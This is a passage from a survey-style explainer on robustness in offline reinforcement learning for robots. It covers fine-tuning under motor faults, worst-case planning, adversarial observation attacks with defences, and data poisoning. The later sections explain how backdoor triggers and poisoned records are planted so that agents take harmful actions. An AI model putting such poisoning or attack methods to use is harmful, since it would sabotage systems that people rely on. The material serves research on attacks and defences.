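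They first trained a policy with TD3+BC on expert data. They then dropped the imitation term and trained the policy online with ordinary TD3 for 1 million steps, applying faults with probability *q*. They had computed these faults in advance by attacking the offline policy. In the simplest version, *q* stayed fixed at 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other robots.

They also tried two schedules over 3 million steps. One raised *q* at a steady rate. The other adapted it to the agent's test scores:

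q ← q + η × (new smoothed score − previous smoothed score)

The smoothed score gives 90% of the weight to the latest test and 10% to the previous smoothed score. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the smoothed score was 0.60 and the latest test gives 0.70, the new smoothed score is 0.69. With HalfCheetah's η of 0.7, *q* rises by 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063. If the smoothed score later falls back to 0.60, *q* falls by the same amount. As long as *q* stays between 0 and 1, it therefore depends only on how much the agent's smoothed score has improved since the start.

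In the table, each cell gives the D4RL score on a healthy robot and then the score under worst-case faults.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 → 13.7 | 96.6 → 12.1 | 119.9 → −21.0 |
| Online from scratch, with faults | 80.9 → 57.0 | 34.2 → 27.6 | 34.4 → 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned without faults | 88.5 → 16.7 | 92.7 → 41.0 | 127.7 → 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned, fixed *q* | 84.3 → 83.5 | 89.7 → 55.3 | 130.0 → 91.6 |
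| Fine-tuned, steadily rising *q* | 76.5 → 79.1 | 88.7 → 76.4 | 123.7 → 117.7 |
| Fine-tuned, adaptive *q* | 97.5 → 81.5 | 93.0 → 75.1 | 130.8 → 118.5 |

Fine-tuning without any faults helped considerably on HalfCheetah and Ant, which suggests that part of the agents' weakness on those tasks came from learning offline. It barely helped on Hopper, so the agent needed experience of faults there.

The loss in score on healthy robots was also mostly in Hopper. With the adaptive schedule, HalfCheetah lost less than 4 points and Ant gained 11, while Hopper lost 14. The size of Hopper's loss is uncertain, because its undisturbed score was 100.2 after 1 million steps, 75.0 after 2 million and 97.5 after 3 million. With the steady schedule, Hopper lost 35 points. Ayabe and colleagues suggest that as faults became more common, healthy steps made up less of the training data and the agent lost some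 of its original skill.

These scores probably overstate the robustness gained. The test faults were new, but the researchers had again found them by searching for faults that harmed the offline policy. A fine-tuned policy produces different movements, so a search aimed at that policy might find faults that harm it more.

The robustness also depended partly on faults lasting a whole episode. In another test, the researchers recalculated the disturbance at every step to lower the offline agent's estimated value. Under this attack, the offline Ant scored 72.1, but the Ant fine-tuned on constant faults with the adaptive schedule scored only 49.6. Fine-tuning on step-by-step disturbances instead raised the score to 97.1.

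When the researchers kept the imitation term during fine-tuning, the agent improved more slowly but ended with only slightly lower scores. Lack of experience with faults therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the pull towards stored actions. This is a weak test, though, because most of the stored actions soon came from the agent itself.

### The shift at the start of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually began with a drop in performance. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2021) showed that performance can drop even when the robot is unchanged. Once an agent trained offline starts acting, it reaches states and actions outside its recorded data, where extrapolation error can mislead its updates. Further experience can eventually correct the errors, but by then the agent may have lost the good policy it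 started with.

Lee and colleagues trained an agent with CQL on medium HalfCheetah data and then fine-tuned it with SAC. When they fine-tuned on only new data, the agent's return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. Mixing the old and new data at random prevented the early drop but slowed learning. With 1 million recorded steps and 10,000 new ones, for example, only about 1% of each training batch would be new.

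Their remedy gives each step a priority based on how typical it is of the agent's current behaviour:

priority = how common the step is online / how common it is in the recordings

The agent then trains mostly on new steps and on the old ones that resemble them. It starts with the average of several pessimistic Q-networks. Pessimism may limit what an offline agent can learn about faults, but it also protects the agent when it first begins to act. In a test on a mixture of medium and expert data, an agent that started with ordinary value estimates fell to an average return of zero at one point, while one that started with CQL's pessimistic estimates avoided this collapse. On random data, which cover the possible actions well, the choice of starting estimates made little difference.

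The problem persists in recent work with real robots. *Robo-ValueRL* (Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2026) freezes the offline policy and trains a small additional network that can adjust its actions only within a fixed limit. The system succeeded in 86% of attempts to insert a chip with millimetre precision. Such a limit protects existing skills but also restricts which faults the robot could compensate for. If a motor delivers 70% of the commanded force, a command of 0.5 has to rise to about 0.71 to produce the same force, and a limit of 0.1 would not allow that increase.

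Fine-tuning also requires a robot that can fall without serious damage, and it can bring out behaviour that an attacker planted in the offline data (see the section on tampered training data).

### Planning for the worst physics

A robust Markov decision process offers an alternative that needs no further interaction. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task, with its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The robust version replaces the single set of probabilities with a collection of possible ones, 𝒫, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

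max over policies π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of the expected return of π under P ]

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is higher than that of a safe action worth 7. If the probability of success could fall to 0.8, the action's worst-case expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the safe action is better in the worst case. The two actions are equally good when the probability of success is 0.85.

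For longer tasks, the learner applies the same idea at every step:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (lowest expected value of the next state over 𝒫)

RFQI, an offline algorithm that Panaganti and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses an update of this kind. It estimates the probabilities from the data and considers the worst case in which at most a fixed share of the total probability shifts to worse outcomes. In the example, a share of 0.1 allows the fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

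Finding the exact worst case takes too much computation for large problems, so practical methods approximate it. The step-by-step form can also be too cautious, because it lets the worst case differ from state to state. For example, it may guard against a motor that is weak whenever the leg pushes off and strong whenever it lands, although a worn motor would be weak throughout.

### Two layers of pessimism

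The learner in the calculation above knew that the original probability was 0.9, but an offline learner has to estimate it. Suppose 360 of the 400 attempts in the dataset succeeded. The estimate is 0.9 with a standard error of 0.015, so allowing for two standard errors, the true probability in the recorded environment may be as low as 0.87. If a change in physics could lower it by a further 0.1, the learner has to plan for 0.77.

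| What the learner allows for | Lowest probability of success | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 8.0 |
| Thin data | 0.87 | 7.4 |
| Changed physics | 0.80 | 6.0 |
| Both | 0.77 | 5.4 |

If the safe action were worth 5.5, only a learner that allowed for both would choose it. Blanchet and colleagues (2023) call this combination "double pessimism".

The two allowances need separate treatment because more data shrinks only one of them. With 40,000 attempts, the allowance for thin data shrinks from 0.03 to 0.003, but the allowance for changed physics stays at 0.1. Recordings from a healthy robot, however many there are, can't show how far its motors will weaken, so the designer has to supply that figure from knowledge of the hardware.

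If the set of possible physics is too small, the real change may fall outside it and the guarantee no longer applies. A learner that allowed for probabilities only as low as 0.87 would choose the risky action over a safe action worth 7, and if the true probability fell to 0.8, it would earn only 6 on average. A set that is too large makes the learner give up reward to guard against changes that never happen. If the set includes a probability of 0.5, the risky action is worth 0 in the worst case, so the learner would choose even a safe action worth 1. If the probability in fact stayed at 0.9, it would earn 7 less on average than with the risky action. In an extreme case, the set includes motors that do not respond at all, so every policy has the same worst case and the learner has no reason to prefer one to another.

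The set must also contain the right kind of change. A wide range of friction values gives no guarantee against a weak motor.

### Which robustness carries over

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared methods of these kinds under the same conditions. Their library covers changes in physical dynamics, observations, actions, rewards, timing, and the appearance or layout of a scene. The largest experiment tested 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones. It used 220 altered conditions, half for online agents and half for offline ones. Nearly all the conditions were physical changes, such as gravity 10% to 40% above or below normal.

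The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. This comparison pools methods built on different standard algorithms, so part of the gap may come from those algorithms.

Domain randomisation, which varies properties such as mass and friction from episode to episode during training, was the online method that did best against physical changes. The best offline approach was to train on futures generated by a learned model of the dynamics. But the robust offline methods, which include RFQI, mostly scored close to the standard algorithms they build on. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets cover too few of the tested changes and that conservative updates may limit the gains.

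Methods were sometimes robust to changes they weren't designed for, but their purpose didn't predict which ones. Domain randomisation, which targets physical changes, also did best when actions took effect late. A version of PPO trained against altered observations, the subject of the next section, did best against both altered observations and altered actions. The best offline method varied with the type of change. These rankings also depend on the task and the exact disturbance, so they are a poor guide to choosing a method for a different robot.

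Delays especially harmed balance. In a separate test, they reduced Hopper's score by about two thirds, since a late correction can make it fall. On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the two policies with the highest scores under other changes survived only about a quarter of episodes when their actions took effect late.

Chen and colleagues also tested several changes at once, as a real robot would encounter them. In Hopper, they altered friction, mass and motor strength, and added pushes, motor noise and delays. The strongest online method and the strongest offline method both fell below half their normal scores, and the combination lowered scores more than any single change did.

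## Small changes to what the agent observes

In an attack on observations, the attacker slightly alters the sensor readings that a robot's policy receives, while the robot and the physics stay as they were in the training data. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists these attacks among the most studied on deep reinforcement learning agents. It notes that attackers usually keep the changes small so that neither people nor monitoring systems notice them.

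In *Towards Robust Policy*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) attacked agents trained offline with TD3+BC, CQL and BCQ. On the simulated robot Walker2d, random noise lowered the agents' scores by at most 2%, while disturbances of similar size chosen to do harm reduced them by up to 75%.

### How the attacker chooses a disturbance

In this threat model, the attacker can alter every observation during deployment, but only within a radius ε of the true observation. Nguyen and colleagues set ε to 0.05. Under the usual definition, each measurement can change by up to ε, so a joint angle of 0.30 could appear as anything from 0.25 to 0.35 while the robot's actual position stays the same.

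They compared four attacks:

- The random attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and requires no knowledge of the agent.
- The actor attack uses the policy network. The attacker looks for the observation that changes the chosen action most, whether or not the new action is worse.
- The critic attack also uses the agent's Q-network. The attacker looks for the observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest estimated value.
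- The robust critic attack does the same with a Q-network of the attacker's own, since an offline agent's value estimates may be wrong. The attacker first runs the victim for up to 10,000 steps in the test environment and trains this network on the results.

If *s* is the true state and *s̃* the altered observation, the critic attack looks for the *s̃* that gives the lowest value of

Q(s, π(s̃))

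The policy chooses an action based on *s̃*, but the consequences depend on *s*. Suppose a robot is leaning forward by 0.02, and its policy steps forward for any positive reading and backward for any negative one. In this state, stepping forward is worth 50 and stepping backward is worth 20. A reading of −0.01 is within the limit and makes the robot step backward, which reduces the value from 50 to 20.

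Random noise does less damage than an attack because its effects on different measurements mostly cancel out. Walker2d's observation has 17 measurements. Suppose an action changed by 1 whenever any one of them changed by 1. An attacker who moved all 17 by 0.05, each in the direction that increases the action, would change the action by 0.85. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would typically change it by 0.05 × √17, or about 0.21.

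### What the attacks cost

The researchers trained each algorithm on three D4RL datasets, with five random seeds for each. One dataset came from an expert, one mixed expert and half-trained behaviour ("medium-expert"), and one contained the experience a policy gathered while training to a medium level ("medium-replay"). The table gives Walker2d scores across all three datasets, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

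| Algorithm | No attack | Random | Actor | Critic | Robust critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 73.0 (−1%) | 70.1 (−5%) | 43.7 (−41%) | 48.2 (−34%) |
| CQL | 55.8 | 54.9 (−2%) | 42.9 (−23%) | 36.7 (−34%) | 13.8 (−75%) |
| BCQ | 49.8 | 48.7 (−2%) | 41.8 (−16%) | 17.2 (−66%) | 16.1 (−68%) |

Attacks on CQL did far more damage when they used a separately trained Q-network than when they used the agent's own, whereas attacks on TD3+BC were more effective with the agent's own network. An agent's score under one attack is therefore only an upper limit on its score under the best attack.

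Nguyen and colleagues also tested TD3+BC on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On a scale where an expert scores 1, its score across the three robots fell from 0.87 to 0.71 with random noise, 0.53 under the actor attack, 0.37 under the critic attack and 0.32 under the robust critic attack.

Most of the loss from random noise came from HalfCheetah. After training on expert data, its score fell from 102.7 to 62.4 on the D4RL scale, while Hopper and Walker2d changed by less than a point. After training on medium-replay data, HalfCheetah also lost less than a point, but its score without noise was only 43, lower than the expert-trained agent's score with noise.

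### Training on disturbed observations

The researchers also tried two defences for TD3+BC. Both apply a consistency loss, like the one for the rotated arm, to disturbed copies of the recorded observations. The actor defence penalises a change in the chosen action, and the critic defence a change in the estimated value:

actor penalty = (π(s̃) − π(s))²

critic penalty = (Q(s̃, a) − Q(s, a))²

The actor defence raised the average score across robots, datasets and attacks from 0.53 to 0.57, and the critic defence raised it to 0.55. Both scores are far below the 0.87 that the undefended agent scored without an attack. Training took 3.05 hours without a defence, 4.55 with the actor defence and 5.56 with the critic defence.

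The defences' effects varied widely around these averages. With the medium-expert data, the actor defence raised Walker2d's score under the critic attack from 43.9 to 70.3 and also improved its score without an attack. On HalfCheetah, the same defence lowered the score without an attack from 91.9 to 66.9 and gave no protection against the robust critic attack. The critic defence made the Walker2d agent trained on expert data perform worse with and without the robust critic attack. The researchers tried five strengths for each penalty and reported the best results, so even the modest average gains may be somewhat overstated.

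### RORL: smoothing with a penalty for unseen states

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) argue in *RORL* that conservatism can itself make an offline agent sensitive to disturbed observations. Offline algorithms concentrate on the recorded states and actions and are not required to treat neighbouring states alike. Value estimates can therefore change sharply between such states, which makes the policy unstable.

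In one experiment, researchers attacked a CQL agent trained on medium Walker2d data. They perturbed recorded states and computed the agent's value estimates for the recorded actions. As the radius of the perturbations grew from 0.05 to 0.14, the estimates moved further from their original values. When the researchers added a smoothing term to CQL's training, the estimates changed less and the agent performed considerably better under attack.

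This is good evidence that CQL's value estimates were not smooth and that smoothing helped. It is weaker evidence that conservatism was the cause, because both agents were conservative. A more direct test would be to vary the strength of CQL's penalty and check whether the value estimates became steeper.

Smoothing creates a problem of its own in offline learning. If a recorded state has a high value, smoothing gives a high value to the states around it, including any just outside the data in which the robot would fall. RORL (robust offline reinforcement learning) therefore combines smoothing with pessimism about nearby unseen states. It trains ten Q-networks and adds three terms:

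- Policy smoothing penalises the difference between the policy's choices for a recorded state and for the disturbed version that changes them most.
- Value smoothing does the same for value estimates, but can penalise an increase more than a decrease. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, a rise from 10 to 12 costs 0.8 × 2² = 3.2, and a fall from 10 to 8 costs 0.2 × 2² = 0.8.
- The penalty for unseen states lowers the estimated value of the policy's action in a disturbed state by the standard deviation of the ten networks' estimates. If a network's estimate is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, its new target is 7.

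As with BCQ's two networks, this penalty is largest where data are scarce.

Without attacks, RORL averaged 85.7 over 15 D4RL datasets. EDAC, a strong method that also uses a group of Q-networks, averaged 82.9, and CQL averaged 70.2. When Yang and colleagues attacked agents with disturbances of up to 0.3 in separate tests on three medium datasets, RORL kept more of its performance than EDAC or a version of SAC with ten Q-networks.

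These two results come from agents trained with different settings. RORL trained on disturbances of at most 0.01 for the tests without attacks and up to 0.07 for the tests with attacks. The average of 85.7 therefore doesn't show that an agent can withstand strong attacks without performing worse when there are none.

Yang and colleagues also removed each term in turn and attacked the resulting Walker2d agents. Removing the penalty for unseen states did the most harm, and removing value smoothing did the least. So conservatism does not always reduce robustness, since RORL depends on being conservative in the right places. But some of the penalty's benefit may come from preventing ordinary extrapolation error. On the same data, SAC with ten Q-networks and no such penalty averaged only 46.7 without any attack, compared with 102.4 for RORL.

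### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues gave these attacks a standard mathematical form in 2020, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step:

1. The environment is in a true state *s*.
2. The attacker sees *s* and chooses an observation *s̃* from a permitted set B(s), usually everything within radius ε.
3. The agent sees only *s̃* and chooses an action.
4. The reward and the next state depend on *s* and that action.

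The agent looks for the policy π with the best return against the worst attacker ν:

max over policies π of [ min over attackers ν of the expected return when the agent takes action π(ν(s)) ]

This is like the robust decision process in the last section, except that the worst case is over the agent's information about its situation rather than over the physics.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the damage an attacker can do is limited by how much the policy's behaviour can change within the permitted set. Smoothing is based on this result. However, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that the early smoothing methods did not protect well against stronger attacks.

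The stronger attackers use reinforcement learning. If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's actions are disturbances and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The critic attack targets one action at a time, using value estimates that assume the agent behaves normally afterwards. A learned attacker can plan ahead, for example by causing a harmless-looking step that allows the next disturbance to make the robot fall.

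The agent's problem is harder because several true states can produce the same observation, but remembering earlier observations can help narrow them down. Suppose a robot on a track observes its position as 1.00 and ε is 0.05, so its true position is between 0.95 and 1.05. It moves forward by exactly 1, which puts it between 1.95 and 2.05, and then observes 2.08. The new observation alone allows positions from 2.03 to 2.13. Together, the two ranges place the robot between 2.03 and 2.05.

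*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent with such a memory could earn more reward than any agent without one, and gives the first algorithm for approximating the best strategies for both the agent and the attacker. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) also treats the true state as partly hidden and bases a defence on this. None of the offline agents that Nguyen and colleagues attacked had a memory.

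### Whether offline data are to blame

Deep reinforcement learning agents that learn online are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that small disturbances to observations could mislead such agents. They used a method from image recognition that takes a single step in the most harmful direction. Training on a fixed dataset therefore can't be the whole explanation for the vulnerability.

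More recently, Nakanishi and colleagues trained SAC online on Walker2d and attacked it with the same radius of 0.05. Its average reward was 5,866 without an attack and 5,601 with random noise. An attack on the agent's value estimates, similar to Nguyen's critic attack, reduced the average to 3,550, and the most harmful learned attacker reduced it to 337.

The attack on value estimates therefore reduced the online agent's reward by 39%, about as much as the 41% that TD3+BC lost offline. The two studies used different algorithms and may have scaled the observations differently, and the online agent's reward varied greatly between episodes. The comparison shows that online agents can lose as much, but it doesn't show whether offline learning makes the problem worse.

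Results in Nguyen's appendix suggest that poor coverage may not be the main cause, since agents trained on broader data did not lose less. Under the robust critic attack, TD3+BC lost an average of 32% after training on expert data, 56% on medium-expert data and 45% on medium-replay data. The medium-expert data led to the greatest loss even though they include expert behaviour as well as other behaviour. On Hopper, the expert-trained and medium-expert agents both scored about 112 without an attack. Under attack, the expert-trained agents scored 102 and the medium-expert ones 54, although the latter differed widely between seeds.

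Broader data made offline agents more robust to failing motors, so the effects of the two kinds of attack seem to depend on data coverage in different ways.

Random noise provides a third check because it is similar in size to the deliberately harmful disturbances but isn't chosen to cause harm. If unfamiliar readings were enough to cause failure, random noise should have done more damage to Walker2d than it did. On HalfCheetah, it did considerable damage after training on expert data, so unfamiliarity may matter more there. However, size is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. If two joints always move together in the recordings, a small disturbance that separates them may be more unfamiliar than a larger one that moves both.

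### Networks that change sharply

Another explanation is that neural networks can respond very differently to neighbouring inputs, however they were trained. The Lipschitz constant L describes the steepest response a policy can have:

change in action ≤ L × change in observation

With a constant of 2, a disturbance of 0.05 can change the action by at most 0.1. With a constant of 40, the same disturbance can change the action by up to 2, enough to take a motor with a range of −1 to 1 from full reverse to full forward.

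*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) limits the Lipschitz constant of policies that imitate a fixed dataset. This directly limits the network's sensitivity to changes in its input and doesn't require more data.

Nakanishi's experiments provide strong evidence for this explanation on Walker2d. Adding a smoothness penalty to SAC, with the same number of training steps, raised the agent's reward under the worst attack from 337 to 5,180. Its reward without an attack hardly changed, at 5,840. The penalty was much less effective on Ant, where the worst attack still reduced the agent's reward from 6,790 to 68.

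Some of the remaining vulnerability may come from the task itself. Nakanishi and colleagues describe an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. With clear vision, the narrow bridge is better. In fog, a small error in the agent's perceived position can make it fall, even if its network responds smoothly to every input. To be robust, the agent needs to plan for such errors and choose the wide bridge, in addition to having a smooth network.

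Training against attacks doesn't remove all of a network's sensitive directions. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) examined agents trained on four Atari games. For each game image, she calculated the small change that would most quickly turn the agent away from its preferred move, then found the single pattern of pixel changes that best summarised these directions over ten episodes.

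Some of the agents had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training designed to keep the preferred move ranked above its alternatives anywhere within a small radius of each observation. The adversarially trained agents still had sensitive directions, but these were concentrated in different parts of the image. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied more over time, with sharper peaks.

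Every network has a direction in which it is most sensitive, so finding one does not show that an attacker could exploit it. Korkmaz's comparison of peaks uses standardised values, which show how uneven an agent's sensitivity was but not how strong it was overall. Adversarial training moved the sensitive directions in the experiments, but it may still have reduced the damage from an attack.

They also suggest that distribution shift can change the directions in which an agent is most sensitive. Korkmaz measured how much of the sensitivity in normal play lies along the main sensitive direction from another run, on a scale from 0 to 1. In BankHeist, a second normal run scored 0.84, a run with altered brightness and contrast scored 0.31, and one with blurred images scored 0.10. Korkmaz also cites her 2023 study, in which natural changes such as blurring did more damage than adversarial ones,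 and adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable than others to the natural changes.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

Both explanations predict that smoothing will work, so its success doesn't support one over the other. Smoothing makes a network less sensitive, but it also trains the agent on disturbed observations that were missing from its data.

A controlled comparison would need four groups of agents with the same algorithm, network and number of records:

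| | Learns from its own actions | Learns from another agent's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Group A | Group B |
| Training with a smoothness penalty | Group C | Group D |

The agents should perform equally well without an attack, and each should face attackers trained specifically against it. If group B lost more than group A, learning offline would have added to the vulnerability. Researchers could then measure how sharply each policy's actions change within the permitted radius. If the two groups lost equally when their policies were equally smooth, offline learning would have increased the vulnerability by making the network more sensitive. This would fit with Ostrovski and colleagues' finding that passive agents' failures depended on how the network generalised from gaps in the data.

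If a difference remained, offline agents might be worse at recovering once a wrong action had taken them outside their training data. Disturbing the readings for a few steps and then stopping would test this. An agent that kept failing after the readings were accurate again would have a recovery problem.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of offline and online agents under disturbed observations. Nguyen and colleagues attacked only offline agents, while Nakanishi and colleagues left out offline learning. In the closest study, on faulty motors, Ayabe and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability came mainly from learning offline. But they disturbed actions instead of observations and used different algorithms for the offline and online agents.

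The evidence so far supports network sensitivity as a cause of vulnerability to small observation changes in both online and offline agents. Offline learning may add to this vulnerability, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Defences since 2025

The best-documented recent defences are for agents that learn online. One approach alternates between training the agent and training an attacker, which roughly doubles the number of steps in the environment. Nakanishi's method, VALT (virtual alternative training), avoids this increase by calculating harmful observations from the agent's own value estimates.

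One version, VALT-EPS, mixes the observation that has the lowest estimated value with random ones. The other, VALT-SOFT, gives each observation a probability proportional to exp(−V/α), where V is the estimated value if the agent acts on that observation, so more harmful observations are more likely. With α = 1, an observation with a value of 8 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with a value of 10.

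The table gives each agent's average reward without an attack and then under the most harmful attack.

| Robot and radius | SAC | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,199 → 2,979 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 3,297 → 3,212 | 3,228 → 2,986 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 5,866 → 337 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 5,604 → 4,981 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 10,985 → −51 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 6,027 → 4,647 | 5,881 → 3,584 |
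| Ant, 0.15 | 6,583 → −1,953 | 6,790 → 68 | 6,332 → 1,487 | 6,719 → 2,757 |

No defence was best on every robot, and Hopper hardly needed one. On HalfCheetah, each of the three defences reduced the agent's reward by more than 40% when there was no attack. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage a failure would do.

Too much adversarial training can also make an agent overly pessimistic. Nakanishi and colleagues found that VALT-SOFT failed on the Ant task when it collected all its experience with disturbed observations, and that an equal mix of disturbed and accurate observations generally worked well. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adapts the strength of the attack to each state.

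*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) introduces Advis, which estimates an agent's worst-case return by reweighting runs collected in ordinary training, as importance sampling does in off-policy evaluation. Advis trains the agent to raise this estimate. The paper reports better worst-case performance and more efficient training than existing methods.

It also finds that the best settings for a learned attacker differ from one agent to another, so an agent may look robust because the attackers in the test were poorly tuned for it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by testing each defence against 2,328 attackers in each environment. Earlier studies used, for example, 30, 50 or 216. Neither Nguyen's attacks nor those in RORL's main experiments used attackers trained by reinforcement learning,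 so the defended offline agents may be less robust than their scores suggest.

A certificate is a mathematical lower bound on an agent's performance that holds for every disturbance within a given limit. Testing can't guarantee such a bound, because a more effective attacker may exist even after thousands have been tried. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) develops these bounds for agents that must avoid rare, very bad outcomes as well as earn a good average return.

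A defence can also do more harm than the attack. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, an undefended SAC agent on a simulated highway was largely robust, but defences that filtered its observations substantially reduced its performance. On LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, attacks seriously reduced performance and smoothing helped.

All these results depend on the permitted radius. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defences based on diffusion models, a type of generative network, can withstand attacks within a fixed radius, even a large one. It therefore studies disturbances that exceed that radius.

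An attacker may also change the scene instead of the sensor readings. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tested this in the cooking game Overcooked by making small changes before the game began, such as placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter. These changes significantly reduced the agents' rewards, even though the agents' observations were accurate and the changes could have arisen in normal play.

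Distribution shift is a more natural explanation here, because Wang and Liu excluded changes that the agents had often encountered. Training on altered kitchens made the agents much more robust, but Wang and Liu first had to use supervised learning to teach them to act sensibly in those kitchens, since an agent that earns no reward has nothing to learn from. Existing defences against disturbed observations were poorly suited to this attack.

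## Tampered training data

The attacks described so far interfere with an agent after it has finished learning. In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier by editing the training data. Offline learning is particularly vulnerable to this because the agent can't check the data by acting in its environment.

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first backdoor attack on offline reinforcement learning datasets. A backdoor is behaviour planted through tampered data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The researchers altered 10% of the records in four public datasets and trained agents on them. The agents worked almost normally until the trigger appeared, then lost 47% to 65% of their performance on average, depending on the task.

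### How a trigger becomes associated with reward

The trigger can be any pattern the attacker can reproduce later. For three simulated robots, it was a fixed combination of three velocity readings, each set to a typical value. For a simulated car, it was a white patch in the corner of the camera image, covering less than 1% of the image.

In the altered records, the trigger appears together with a harmful action and a high reward, so an algorithm that looks for rewarding actions learns that the harmful action earns a high reward whenever the trigger is present. Gong and colleagues identified harmful actions by training a separate agent on the same data to earn as little reward as possible. If they had instead given the recorded actions low rewards, an agent trained on the altered data would have avoided those actions when it saw the trigger, but it might have chosen harmless ones.

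Pessimism offers little protection here, because the attacker has added the harmful action to the data. The trigger is also familiar to the agent, since it appears in about 100,000 of the million records in the Walker2d dataset. The consequence of the action differs between training and deployment, because the action has a high reward in the records but makes the robot fall when the agent takes it.

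The researchers trained nine offline algorithms on each poisoned dataset. The table gives the average returns for four of them, first without the trigger and then with the trigger present for 20 consecutive steps.

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3,544 → 699 | 4,174 → 2,296 | 835 → 303 | 400 → 207 |
| CQL | 3,075 → 1,951 | 4,700 → 1,710 | 3,507 → 1,656 | 419 → 216 |
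| IQL | 3,570 → 858 | 4,451 → 1,586 | 1,629 → 724 | 420 → 379 |
| TD3+BC | 3,564 → 732 | 4,555 → 1,924 | 2,946 → 796 | 49 → −18 |

For the robots, 20 steps are only 2% of a full run. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents scored an average of 3.4% less than agents trained on clean data, which a developer could easily miss. The trigger had only a minor effect on agents trained on clean data, so the planted association, rather than the disturbance to the readings, caused most of the poisoned agents' loss with the trigger present.

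Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the nine algorithms is immune. That holds for each algorithm's average over the four tasks, but some algorithms lost little performance on individual tasks. IQL lost only 9% on the driving task. An offline version of SAC lost nothing on Hopper, though it had barely learned to hop even without the tampering.

The trigger did much less damage when the researchers showed it for 20 single steps, 50 steps apart, than when they showed it for 20 steps in a row. Hopper's performance fell 28% instead of 63%, and Walker2d's fell 15% instead of 65%. A robot can probably recover from one bad action more easily than from 20 in a row.

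### Fine-tuning and imitation

Developers often fine-tune agents on clean data, but this did little to weaken the backdoors in experiments by Gong and colleagues. They fine-tuned the poisoned agents for a tenth of the original training time, using the clean records that the poisoned records had replaced. Performance with the trigger present improved by 8.1% on HalfCheetah, 3.4% on Hopper and 1.2% on the driving task, and fell by 0.9% on Walker2d.

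A likely reason is that the clean records never contain the trigger, so, as in the earlier two-step example, nothing in them corrects what the agent has learned to do when the trigger appears. Longer fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor, since changing a network's weights can change how it responds to inputs that are not in the data.

Backdoors can also be planted in agents that learn without rewards. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tampered with demonstrations from a car racing game that agents learned to imitate. They added a small red patch to some of the images in which the expert accelerated, without changing any of the actions. After they marked 2.3% of the dataset, the patch made the trained agent accelerate almost every time. Without the patch, the agent's average score was 839, compared with 841 for an agent trained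 on clean data.

They then showed the patch to a poisoned agent 100 times per run. Showing it at random moments lowered the agent's average score only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road does little harm. When they chose moments when the agent was almost certain that another action was right, the average fell to about −4,700, with wide variation between runs. When the planted association makes the car accelerate in a sharp bend, the car ends up in places that the demonstrations don't cover. Ordinary distribution shift can then cause further errors, which compound.

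### Removing rare sequences

Some attacks need no trigger. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) altered 1% of the records, changing the recorded states and actions by less than 5% of their largest value. Across four algorithms and four tasks, the trained agents lost an average of 83% of their reward. The loss rose to 90% when the attacker chose which records to alter using features learned by its own agent.

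The researchers sorted the recorded steps into a few typical behaviours and found the rarest sequences of these behaviours. They then altered those sequences to resemble common ones, which removed much of the dataset's variety but left most of its records unchanged.

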